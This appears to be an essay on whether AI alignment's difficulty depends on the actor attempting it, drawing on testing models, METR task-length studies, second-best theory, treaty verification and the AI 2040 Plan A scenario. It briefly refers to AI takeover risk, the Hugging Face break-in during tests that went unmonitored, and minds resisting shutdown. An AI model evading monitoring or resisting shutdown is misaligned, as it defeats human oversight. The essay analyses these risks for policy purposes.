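A very patient civilization could avoid AI for a while and copy human brains into computers instead. Carlsmith points out that sufficiently faithful copies would start with human motives, whereas developers have to instill motives in an AI. But copying a brain accurately may turn out to be harder than giving an AI good motives. Carlsmith also doubts that human motives would make the copies safe once they had the power to take over. People tolerate one another largely because nobody normally has that power, and they aren't especially willing to let others modify them or shut them down.

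We can allow for these choices by asking how well each actor does with the best design available to it:

V(a) = the largest S(p, a) among the designs p that actor a could build

Suppose a racing company can build only a standard design and has a 20 percent chance of aligning it. A patient civilization would have a 50 percent chance with the same design, or a 90 percent chance if it waited twenty years for a mathematical design. Its advantage is 30 percentage points if we hold the design fixed and 70 if we let it choose. Both figures are meaningful, though only the first compares the two actors on the same problem. The claim "alignment is easy for a patient civilization" could refer to either.

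Von Kriegstein faces a similar question in deciding which advantages belong to the agent. A rich child who pays for an expensive car hasn't done anything difficult, even though the average person couldn't afford it. The violinist Jascha Heifetz did something difficult when he played the caprices, even though he found them easy. Von Kriegstein therefore wants to treat wealth as an external advantage, which makes the task less difficult, and talent as an internal one, which lets a person do more difficult things.

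Dath ilan's intelligence is an internal advantage by this test. International cooperation can be internal or external, depending on the actor. For an American president, China's cooperation is external, like money, and makes the president's task easier. But it is internal to humanity as a whole, which includes China. A treaty therefore makes alignment less difficult if the actor is one country, but makes the actor better at alignment if the actor is humanity.

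### When two actors rank the problems differently

Suppose we have settled the actors and the problems. Each S(p, a) then has a value, or at least a narrow range, and it is no objection that different actors have different values. But people also want to say that one problem is harder than another, and actors can disagree about that. Here are some invented figures:

| | Patient actor | Racing actor |
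|---|---|---|
| Problem X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Problem Y | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Problem X might need many years of careful checking that nearly always works. Problem Y might depend on a single idea that somebody may or may not have, and waiting would help only a little. X is easier than Y for the patient actor but harder for the racing actor. Both rankings are correct, and there is no further fact about which problem is really harder.

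How problems rank by difficulty can therefore depend on the actor. Olah's line from "steam engine" through "Apollo" to "P vs. NP" puts all problems in a single order. That works if everyone we care about would rank them the same way, or if we use one actor throughout. Otherwise, alignment could be harder than the Apollo program for a company in a race but easier than the Apollo program for dath ilan.

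Educational testing has a model that rules such reversals out. In the 1960s the Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed a way to separate how able a pupil is from how difficult a question is. If S is the chance of a right answer, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of S/(1 − S), and the Rasch model says:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

When one pupil attempts two questions, the pupil's ability cancels out of the comparison, so the gap in log-odds between the questions is the same for every pupil. Likewise, the gap between two pupils is the same for every question. If this model held for civilizations and technical problems, changing the reference actor would shift the log-odds of solving every problem by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. In that strong sense, difficulty would belong to the problem.

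The invented figures don't fit the Rasch model, in which the gap in log-odds between two actors equals the difference in their abilities and so is the same on every problem. On problem X, the log-odds are 2.20 for the patient actor and −1.39 for the racing one, a gap of 3.58. On problem Y they are 0.85 and 0, a gap of 0.85. The patient actor's odds of success are therefore 36 times the racing actor's on X but only 2.3 times on Y. For the model to hold, the patient actor would need a 97 percent chance on Y instead of 70, and then Y would be the easier problem for both.

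Testing experts often use a looser model that can handle this. It gives each question a slope as well as a difficulty, so that some questions separate strong pupils from weak ones more sharply than others do:

log-odds of success = slope × (ability − difficulty)

If we set the racing actor's ability at 0 and the patient actor's at 1, problem X has a slope of 3.58 and problem Y a slope of 0.85. The two problems are equally hard for an actor about halfway between, which would have roughly a 61 percent chance of solving either one. X is harder than Y for less patient actors and easier for more patient ones.

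Even this model assumes that actors differ in only one kind of ability. Intelligence would have to help most with the same problems as patience, which seems unlikely. Some problems mainly need brilliant people and others mainly need a lot of work, as the comparison of Maxwell's equations with the rocket suggested.

Forecasts about alignment show the same uneven gaps. By the estimates of three AI 2040 authors, moving from a race to Plan A multiplies the odds of avoiding a takeover by about 3.5 for Greenblatt, nearly 8 for Lifland and at least 21 for Kokotajlo. If the three differed only about how hard alignment is, the Rasch model would require the same multiplier for all of them. The test is imperfect because each estimate averages over many guesses about the technical facts, and averaging can make the multipliers unequal even if the model holds for every guess. Still, the gaps suggest that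 these forecasters also disagree about how much an actor gains from being careful, which a single number for difficulty wouldn't capture.

### Two measures that depend on a reference

Some measures depend on a reference but are hardly less useful as a result. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because any program that prints them can be little shorter than one that lists them all.

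The length of the program depends on the programming language, so complexity is always relative to a reference machine. But any general-purpose machine can run programs written for any other, given a translator. Suppose translators between two machines take at most 1,000 bits in either direction. Then a string's complexity can differ by at most 1,000 bits between the machines, however long the string is, so the choice of machine matters for short strings but hardly at all for very long ones. If one string is more than 2,000 bits more complex than another on the first machine, it is also more complex on the second.

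METR's measure of AI progress also uses a reference, and the choice of reference matters much more there. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals who knew the field but hadn't worked on the particular project. They then found the task length, in human time, at which each AI succeeded half the time. For OpenAI's o3, that length was about 110 minutes.

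METR also tried several real fixes from one of its own software projects, and timed both outside contractors and the project's maintainers on four of them. Three of the fixes took a maintainer five minutes each, while contractors needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's work still needed changes before METR could use it. The contractors were about 5 to 18 times slower. If the same were true of all METR's tasks, using maintainers as the baseline would have cut o3's 110 minutes to between 6 and 22.

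How much slower contractors were than maintainers varied from task to task. If they had been 16 times slower on everything, switching baselines would only have changed the unit, like switching from miles to kilometers. But for maintainers, the fourth fix took four times as long as any of the others, while for contractors it took only 1.2 to 1.6 times as long. Four comparisons are very few, and the order didn't change, since the fourth fix took the longest for both groups.

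The order of difficulty did change when METR compared people with AIs. The AIs failed in all 30 attempts at one of the five-minute fixes, writing simple comments in ten files, which Kwa and colleagues call the simplest task for the maintainers. They could consistently add a missing step that creates a folder, which had also taken a maintainer about five minutes. Contractors and AIs both did worse than maintainers, but for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the AIs knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code.

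*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes the point more generally. Some simple tasks in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics take people very little time but are hard for AIs, and AIs can quickly do some tasks that would take people extremely long. METR's formula can't represent such reversals because it orders tasks by human time and treats longer tasks as harder for every AI.

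The time humans needed for a task was still a useful guide to its difficulty for AI models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* took the clarity of METR's trend as a sign that METR was measuring something real. The AI models also tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, so the same tasks apparently tend to be hard for similar actors.

### Which of the two alignment resembles

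Changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, because one universal machine can imitate another using a program of fixed length. Yudkowsky's textbook from the future might play a similar role for knowledge about alignment, since a text of limited length would let a less knowledgeable civilization do much of what a more knowledgeable one can. If knowledge were the only difference between dath ilan and us, the comparison might come out much the same whichever civilization we took as the reference, apart from an allowance for the length of the textbook.

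A company in a race can't get the other advantages, such as twenty unhurried years or a second chance at the critical try, from a text. These advantages also help much more with some problems than with others, so which of two problems is harder can depend on who is solving them.

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* suggests measuring difficulty by how large or complex the training data, including all feedback, must be before an AI does what people want. This measure looks closer to Kolmogorov complexity. One could plot a curve of the AI's capability against the complexity of the feedback it needs, and alignment would be harder if more powerful AIs needed disproportionately more complex feedback. This would make difficulty a property of the technology rather than of the people using it. But the curve depends on the AI's architecture, and no theorem limits how much it can change from one architecture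 to another.

The difficulty of alignment is probably more like METR's task lengths. A statement about it can be true and useful, but it depends on who sets the baseline, and changing the baseline doesn't multiply every difficulty by the same constant. METR can address this by hiring both groups and timing them, but nobody can do that with civilizations.

Very large differences in difficulty should still hold whichever actor we choose. Medieval alchemists and NASA would both find it easier to cross a river than to land on Mars. If alignment were far harder than anything people have done, most actors would probably agree on that. The choice of actor matters more if alignment is near the limit of what a civilization can manage.

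### Limits that apply to every actor

One kind of claim about difficulty needs no reference actor. A lower bound in computer science is a proof that solving a certain problem takes at least a certain amount of some resource, whoever solves it, so it holds for dath ilan as much as for us.

Nayebi (2025) looks for limits of this sort in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, which treats alignment as reaching agreement. In the simplest case, Alice, a human, and Rob, a robot, work on a task that could be in any of D states. They start with different beliefs about which state it is in, and each wants to estimate a quantity that depends on the state. They take turns sending messages, and each message lets the recipient rule out some states. They agree once their estimates are within a small distance ε of each other, with a chance of failure below δ.

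Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power can reach agreement in a number of messages that grows at most in proportion to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the task. If the agents start with the same beliefs, an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lets them agree in a number of messages that doesn't depend on D. But people and AIs can't count on starting with the same beliefs, and D can be enormous. A task with 100 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, and sending that many messages at a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years.

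That result is only an upper limit on how long agreement needs to take. Nayebi's lower bound rules out any general method of speeding up alignment once the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially. Nayebi also finds that agents with limited computing power who sometimes misunderstand each other can still reach agreement, but that it takes them exponentially longer.

These theorems cover every actor, but only for a demanding version of the problem, in which people and AIs must agree closely about every task. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks only for one pivotal task and some survivors. Nayebi also describes conditions that make alignment more feasible, such as finding a way around the huge number of possible states. A civilization might do that by giving its AI a narrow job, as dath ilan's researchers would in an emergency.

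Lower bounds are therefore good evidence that some versions of alignment are impossible for any actor, but they can't show that alignment is easy for anyone. A limit that applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power also can't explain why dath ilan would succeed where we would fail.

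## What the comparison with an ideal civilization hides

Even if we knew exactly what an ideal civilization was like and how likely it was to align a superintelligence, we couldn't simply copy its policies. Such a civilization might slow down, inspect every data center and wait for good evidence, but a real government or company that did only one of these could make matters worse.

### Following half of a plan

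By the mid-1950s, economists knew that, under strict assumptions, perfectly competitive markets leave no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if some markets can't be made perfectly competitive, governments should not necessarily make the others as competitive as they can. Their result is called the theory of the second best.

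Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, explains that the mathematics has nothing specifically to do with economics. We want to make some quantity F as large as possible by choosing n variables, while a constraint G limits which combinations we can have. At the ideal point, every variable i satisfies

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

where Fᵢ is how fast F rises as we increase variable i, and Gᵢ is the same for G. In words, the rate at which we would be willing to trade one variable for another equals the rate at which the constraint lets us. Now suppose something we can't change forces F₁/Fₙ to equal k × G₁/Gₙ, where k isn't 1. In general, the best we can then do breaks the other equations too.

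In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) gives the example of a small country that makes one good and imports two others. Ideally, it would have no tariffs. But if it can't change the tariff on one import, the best tariff on the other usually isn't zero. If people use the two imports together, like printers and ink, the government should subsidize the second to offset the tax on the first. If they use the second import with the domestic good instead, the government should tax it more heavily than the first.

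A pause in AI development that only some developers observe raises a similar problem. Suppose a careful company is a year ahead of a careless rival, and whoever builds superintelligence first determines what happens to everyone. The careful company has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence without pausing, 20 percent if it first spends almost a year on safety, and 10 percent if it spends two years. The rival has a 60 percent chance of causing one.

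| Careful company | Risk if the rival also pauses for two years | Risk if the rival doesn't pause |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't pause | 30% | 30% |
| Pauses for almost a year | 20% | 20% |
| Pauses for two years | 10% | 60% |

Ideally, both companies would pause for two years. If the rival won't, the careful company causes the worst outcome in the table by pausing for two years anyway, and would do better with a shorter pause. The theorem's practical lesson still applies here, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case. It assumes that small changes in policy have small effects, but here the risk jumps as soon as the pause outlasts the company's lead.

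The careful company may also need to do things that would be pointless in an ideal world like dath ilan. *If Bad Guys Don't Pause Do You* suggests that it lobby for rules that slow everyone down and publish frightening demonstrations, starting with its competitors' models. It could also let its employees unionize, so that it is less bound to short-term shareholder returns.

The theorem shows only that copying part of an ideal needn't help, though, which is much weaker than showing that it usually does harm. It also applies only when the parts interact, as Schwarz points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. A pause interacts strongly with what rivals do, but many safety measures hardly interact with it. For example, OpenAI would have gained from running its monitoring software during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, whatever its competitors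 did.

Schwarz adds that if we describe outcomes by the things we value for their own sake, the best outcome we can reach may still be the one closest to the ideal. So it can make sense to aim for what an ideal civilization would achieve even where copying its methods would be foolish. Lipsey advises giving up on calculating the best policy for a whole economy and instead using a lot of judgment to make particular improvements in particular situations.

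### What it costs to get there

A description of an ideal civilization usually starts with its institutions already in place. Actual people have to build those institutions first, and somebody might misuse them.

In AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, America and China can inspect nearly all the world's AI chips. One critic fears that they could also read almost everything people ask an AI. The plan lets companies process some consumer conversations without keeping a record, but only on computing power equivalent to at most 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. It allows the equivalent of 100 million more H100s with a weaker, probabilistic version of this protection, and 100 billion with none. At those limits, only about 0.1 percent of the computing power would have any such protection. The plan has elaborate ways to stop either country from leaving the deal but, the critic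 says, none to make governments keep their privacy promises.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private computing. The author also thinks surveillance would be worse under the less cooperative plans, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AIs and the public would know less about them. Another commenter was more pessimistic, arguing that any plan for dealing with AI risk without concentrating power has a nearly identical version that gives the power to whoever carries it out, and that those people would always prefer that version.

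Scott Alexander thinks the talk of dystopia is exaggerated. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he compares the proposed rules with American rules for drugs like Xanax, whose makers and sellers also have to register and accept inspections. Those rules cause a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but they haven't led to tyranny. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt only half of the plan, banning new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without requiring companies to publish their research. The plan relies on that requirement to spread power, so the ban alone would concentrate it. This is another example of the second-best problem, and it puts civil liberties at stake as well as safety.

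The people who enforce the rules matter too. One Astral Codex Ten reader imagined the government sending immigration agents to hunt for illegal data centers, and doubted that the agents would take much care to avoid false alarms. Another replied that agents can shut down a data center without detaining anyone, which makes mistakes less harmful.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. In Friedman's view, Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, with America suddenly directing its industry the way China does and China becoming as open to auditors as America. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks an American government alarmed about AI would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to follow Plan A, and believes it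 already has the legal power to take them over.

Even after governments sign an agreement, it may not last. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms-control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and finds that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Countries made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including the now-expired New START. According to Friedman, *AI 2040: Plan A* itself estimates about a 48 percent chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, which is equivalent to a constant risk of a little over 6 percent a year.

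AI may be harder to limit by treaty than missiles were. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons that inspectors can count and limit. Plan A would address this by counting chips instead of AIs, and Friedman agrees that large data centers are easier to observe than ordinary software development. But *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that counting chips does not stop an official from interpreting ambiguous evidence about an AI in whatever way is convenient.

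Some evidence is more hopeful. Wan and colleagues describe how a group of countries, frustrated by vetoes at the United Nations, began separate talks on cluster munitions in 2007. They set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups, and 111 states signed the resulting convention. But the United States, Russia and China didn't sign, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries that matter most. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that an AI agreement could become more stable over time, because powerful AIs might be able to hold a rising country to promises that it normally couldn't bind its future self to keep.

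We also have to compare the drawbacks of Plan A with those of what would happen without it. The critics are right that an ideal plan can hide its drawbacks, but the drawbacks of our current course are just as easy to overlook. AI companies already read some private conversations and decide what to do about them, without a treaty. Alexander notes that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who went on to kill eight people in Canada. The company's leaders decided not to.

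### The least careful developer

People who call a civilization competent or incompetent are usually describing something like its average behavior, which may be the wrong thing to look at with AI.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of finding a good alignment method this year. The chance that at least one finds it is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If each also has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a lethal AI this year, the chance that at least one does is also 65 percent. Having more developers raises both chances, which helps with discovery if the others can use what one finds, but makes restraint harder because a single release may be enough to cause a disaster.

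Differences between developers can make restraint even harder. If nine of the ten would never release the lethal AI and the tenth certainly would, the average chance per developer is still 10 percent, but somebody is certain to release it.

Yudkowsky described a future like this in his 2021 chat. The Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal the code for an AGI. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France passes it to three French companies, and everyone dies. Most of the governments in this story behave well. A treaty that improved the average developer might not help such a world if it left the worst one unchanged.

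Still, the least careful developer doesn't always decide the outcome. It may be years behind, or lack the chips to build anything dangerous. If careful developers built powerful AI first, their AIs might be able to contain a reckless one, as Karnofsky hopes. If defense is easy enough, improving the average developer could help a lot, because better developers would be better at defending everyone else.

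### Blaming people and blaming the technology

The claim that a competent civilization could align AI is about technology, but it can easily sound like a judgment of people, as if failure would mean we were foolish or wicked. That judgment may be unfair even if the claim is true. Blaming "our civilization" spreads the responsibility over everyone, though most people have no say in how a handful of companies train their AIs.

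Some people inside AI companies also have little choice. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky complained that researchers earn status and higher salaries by publishing discoveries, which brings AGI closer. He thought it was futile to wish that everyone would act against their incentives, so he wanted companies to let researchers keep results secret and still get promoted. If he is right, the managers who decide on promotions are more to blame than a junior researcher who publishes.

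The opposite mistake is to excuse people by blaming the technology. Controlling advanced AI may be very hard, but that doesn't explain why nobody had switched on the monitoring software before the Hugging Face break-in.

We can avoid both mistakes by asking what a particular person knew, what they could have done, and what they would have had to give up to do it. Someone who does everything we could reasonably ask hasn't behaved badly just because dath ilan would have done better.

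### Pessimism that fulfills itself

In a preface to the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky passed on a reminder from another researcher, Andrew Critch, that people won't try to coordinate if they think coordination is impossible. Yudkowsky added that at least some of the leading people at companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to prefer coordinating to destroying the world. He was pessimistic mainly about what would happen once the technology had spread further.

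Some people who worry about AI share this pessimism. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists common reasons for not trying, including that it would be "absurdly ambitious" to base coordination on convincing people of the risk, since even AI professors are so hard to convince.

Carlsmith's example of two countries shows how a forecast like this could be self-fulfilling. Suppose each country considers a world led by its rival half as good as one it leads itself. If a country thinks the chance that its rival will go slowly is q, then on his figures going slowly is worth 0.675q + 0.2(1 − q) to it, and racing is worth 0.5q + 0.35(1 − q). Going slowly is better if q is above about 0.46, so an adviser who persuades the government to lower its estimate from 50 percent to 40 also persuades it to race. If the same thing happens in the other country, both will race, as their advisers thought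 likely.

Forecasters shouldn't respond by feigning optimism, because false hope can do as much harm as false despair. In the same example, a country that goes slowly while its rival races gets only 0.2, when it could have had 0.35 by racing. But forecasters can state what their estimates assume, such as that nobody runs a serious campaign for a treaty, and check those assumptions. A poll, for instance, could have tested Yudkowsky's assumption that a moratorium had no popular support. Governments can use inspections to raise q without trusting anyone more than they do now.

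### Ideal and nonideal theory

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether it helps to study a perfect society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles would govern a perfectly just society. He assumed that nearly everyone would comply with them and that the society wasn't too poor or troubled to put them into practice. He called this ideal theory and thought it had to come first, because we can't deal systematically with actual injustice until we know what justice is. Nonideal theory then asks what to do when people don't comply or conditions are bad.

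Carlsmith's ideal slowdown resembles Rawls's ideal theory because it assumes that every relevant developer complies. AI 2040: Plan A mixes ideal and nonideal theory because it idealizes only America.

According to *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology*, the philosopher Charles Mills, one of the best-known critics of ideal theory, objected to its reliance on idealization "to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". Stanley, in *The legacy of Charles Mills*, says Mills thought that philosophers who focused only on ideal justice came to treat racism and oppression as incidental, when they were part of how society worked. Someone could make a similar complaint about dath ilan. If we think of commercial rivalry as a regrettable departure from how a sensible world would develop AI, we may forget that rivalry is a large part of why anyone is developing it so fast.

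Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò defends ideal theory against Mills in *Uncommon Features*, drawing on work by Leif Hancox-Li. Táíwò argues that, strictly speaking, neither ideal nor nonideal theories make claims about the actual world, so critics are wrong to accuse them of misdescribing it. On this view, a story about dath ilan can't misdescribe Earth, though a reader can wrongly assume that what works in dath ilan would work on Earth.

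I think Táíwò's defense is right, but it doesn't fully answer Mills, who also worried about what philosophers focused on, and even a true theory can distract people. Whether dath ilan distracts its readers depends on what they do next, and many of the people who discuss it also spend a lot of time on actual companies and governments.

Amartya Sen questioned whether we need the ideal at all. We can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest. Likewise, we don't need to ask what dath ilan would do to see that monitoring AI agents during tests is better than not monitoring them. The ideal is more useful when the options differ in several ways, or when a step that looks good now might prevent something better later.

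### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have a related dispute about how far people should take their own failings into account. In 1986, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, so the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. If he declined, someone less qualified would write a decent review.

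Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action available to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he should not, because they judge an option by what would actually happen if he took it. Possibilists can object that actualism lets him use his own laziness as an excuse. Actualists can reply that possibilism tells him to do something that will leave the book without a review.

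An AI company might face this problem when it decides whether to build more powerful systems. The best plan available might be to start building and stop at the first serious warning sign. But if the company would in fact explain the warning away, an actualist would tell it not to start. A government deciding whether to take control of the world's AI chips faces the same problem, because it could use that power well but might not.

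The dispute is about a person's own future choices, but much of the argument about AI is about other people's. A company that expects its rivals to ignore a pause isn't making excuses for itself, and neither is the editor who expects Procrastinate to miss his deadline. Greenblatt can't make governments cooperate, so his decision to prepare for the plans with less political will is reasonable too. But for humanity as a whole, or for two governments that could sign a treaty together, "we wouldn't cooperate anyway" begins to sound like the professor's excuse.

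Procrastinate also has a third option. He can accept and ask a colleague to pester him every week until he finishes. Similarly, a company can give outsiders, in advance, the power to halt its training runs. This changes what the company would do, so the actualist and the possibilist can recommend the same thing. The arrangement works only if the company can't take the power back when it becomes inconvenient, which is why Gyges's complaint about METR's revocable authority matters.

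### What the comparison is good for

Despite these problems, an ideal actor can help us find out which missing resource matters most. We can start with the actual world and add one advantage at a time. In the example of the partial pause, making the careful company willing to wait two years would achieve nothing or make things worse. Giving it a lead of slightly more than two years would let it cut the risk to 10 percent by itself. Persuading the rival to pause would do the same. A campaigner who saw this would spend less time asking the careful company to be more careful and more time persuading its rival to pause.

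In Yudkowsky's thought experiments, a textbook from the future and a century of retries both let people learn which ideas fail without dying in the process. If he is right that either would probably be enough, safe ways to get that information should be very valuable, even to a civilization with none of dath ilan's other advantages.

The comparison also gives people a standard for judging proposals. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says the reason he remembers best for publishing the scenario is that "it's supposed to be a floor". When a politician proposes to ban data centers, retrain workers, or weaken safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where the politician thinks this will lead, and demand something better if the result wouldn't be as good as Plan A.

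That is a good test of someone's vision of the future but a bad test of a single law, because almost any law Congress might pass this year would fall short of a world in which America makes only good choices. The scenario's writers seem to understand this, since they call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". *What Plan A Cannot Verify* reports that they also ask critics to compare it with real alternatives, not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy".

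Friedman is much more critical of the plan but would still keep it as a distant possible endpoint and begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. A crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing is nowhere near as good as Plan A, but the two governments could set one up without agreeing about superintelligence, and they would probably need one before agreeing on anything harder.
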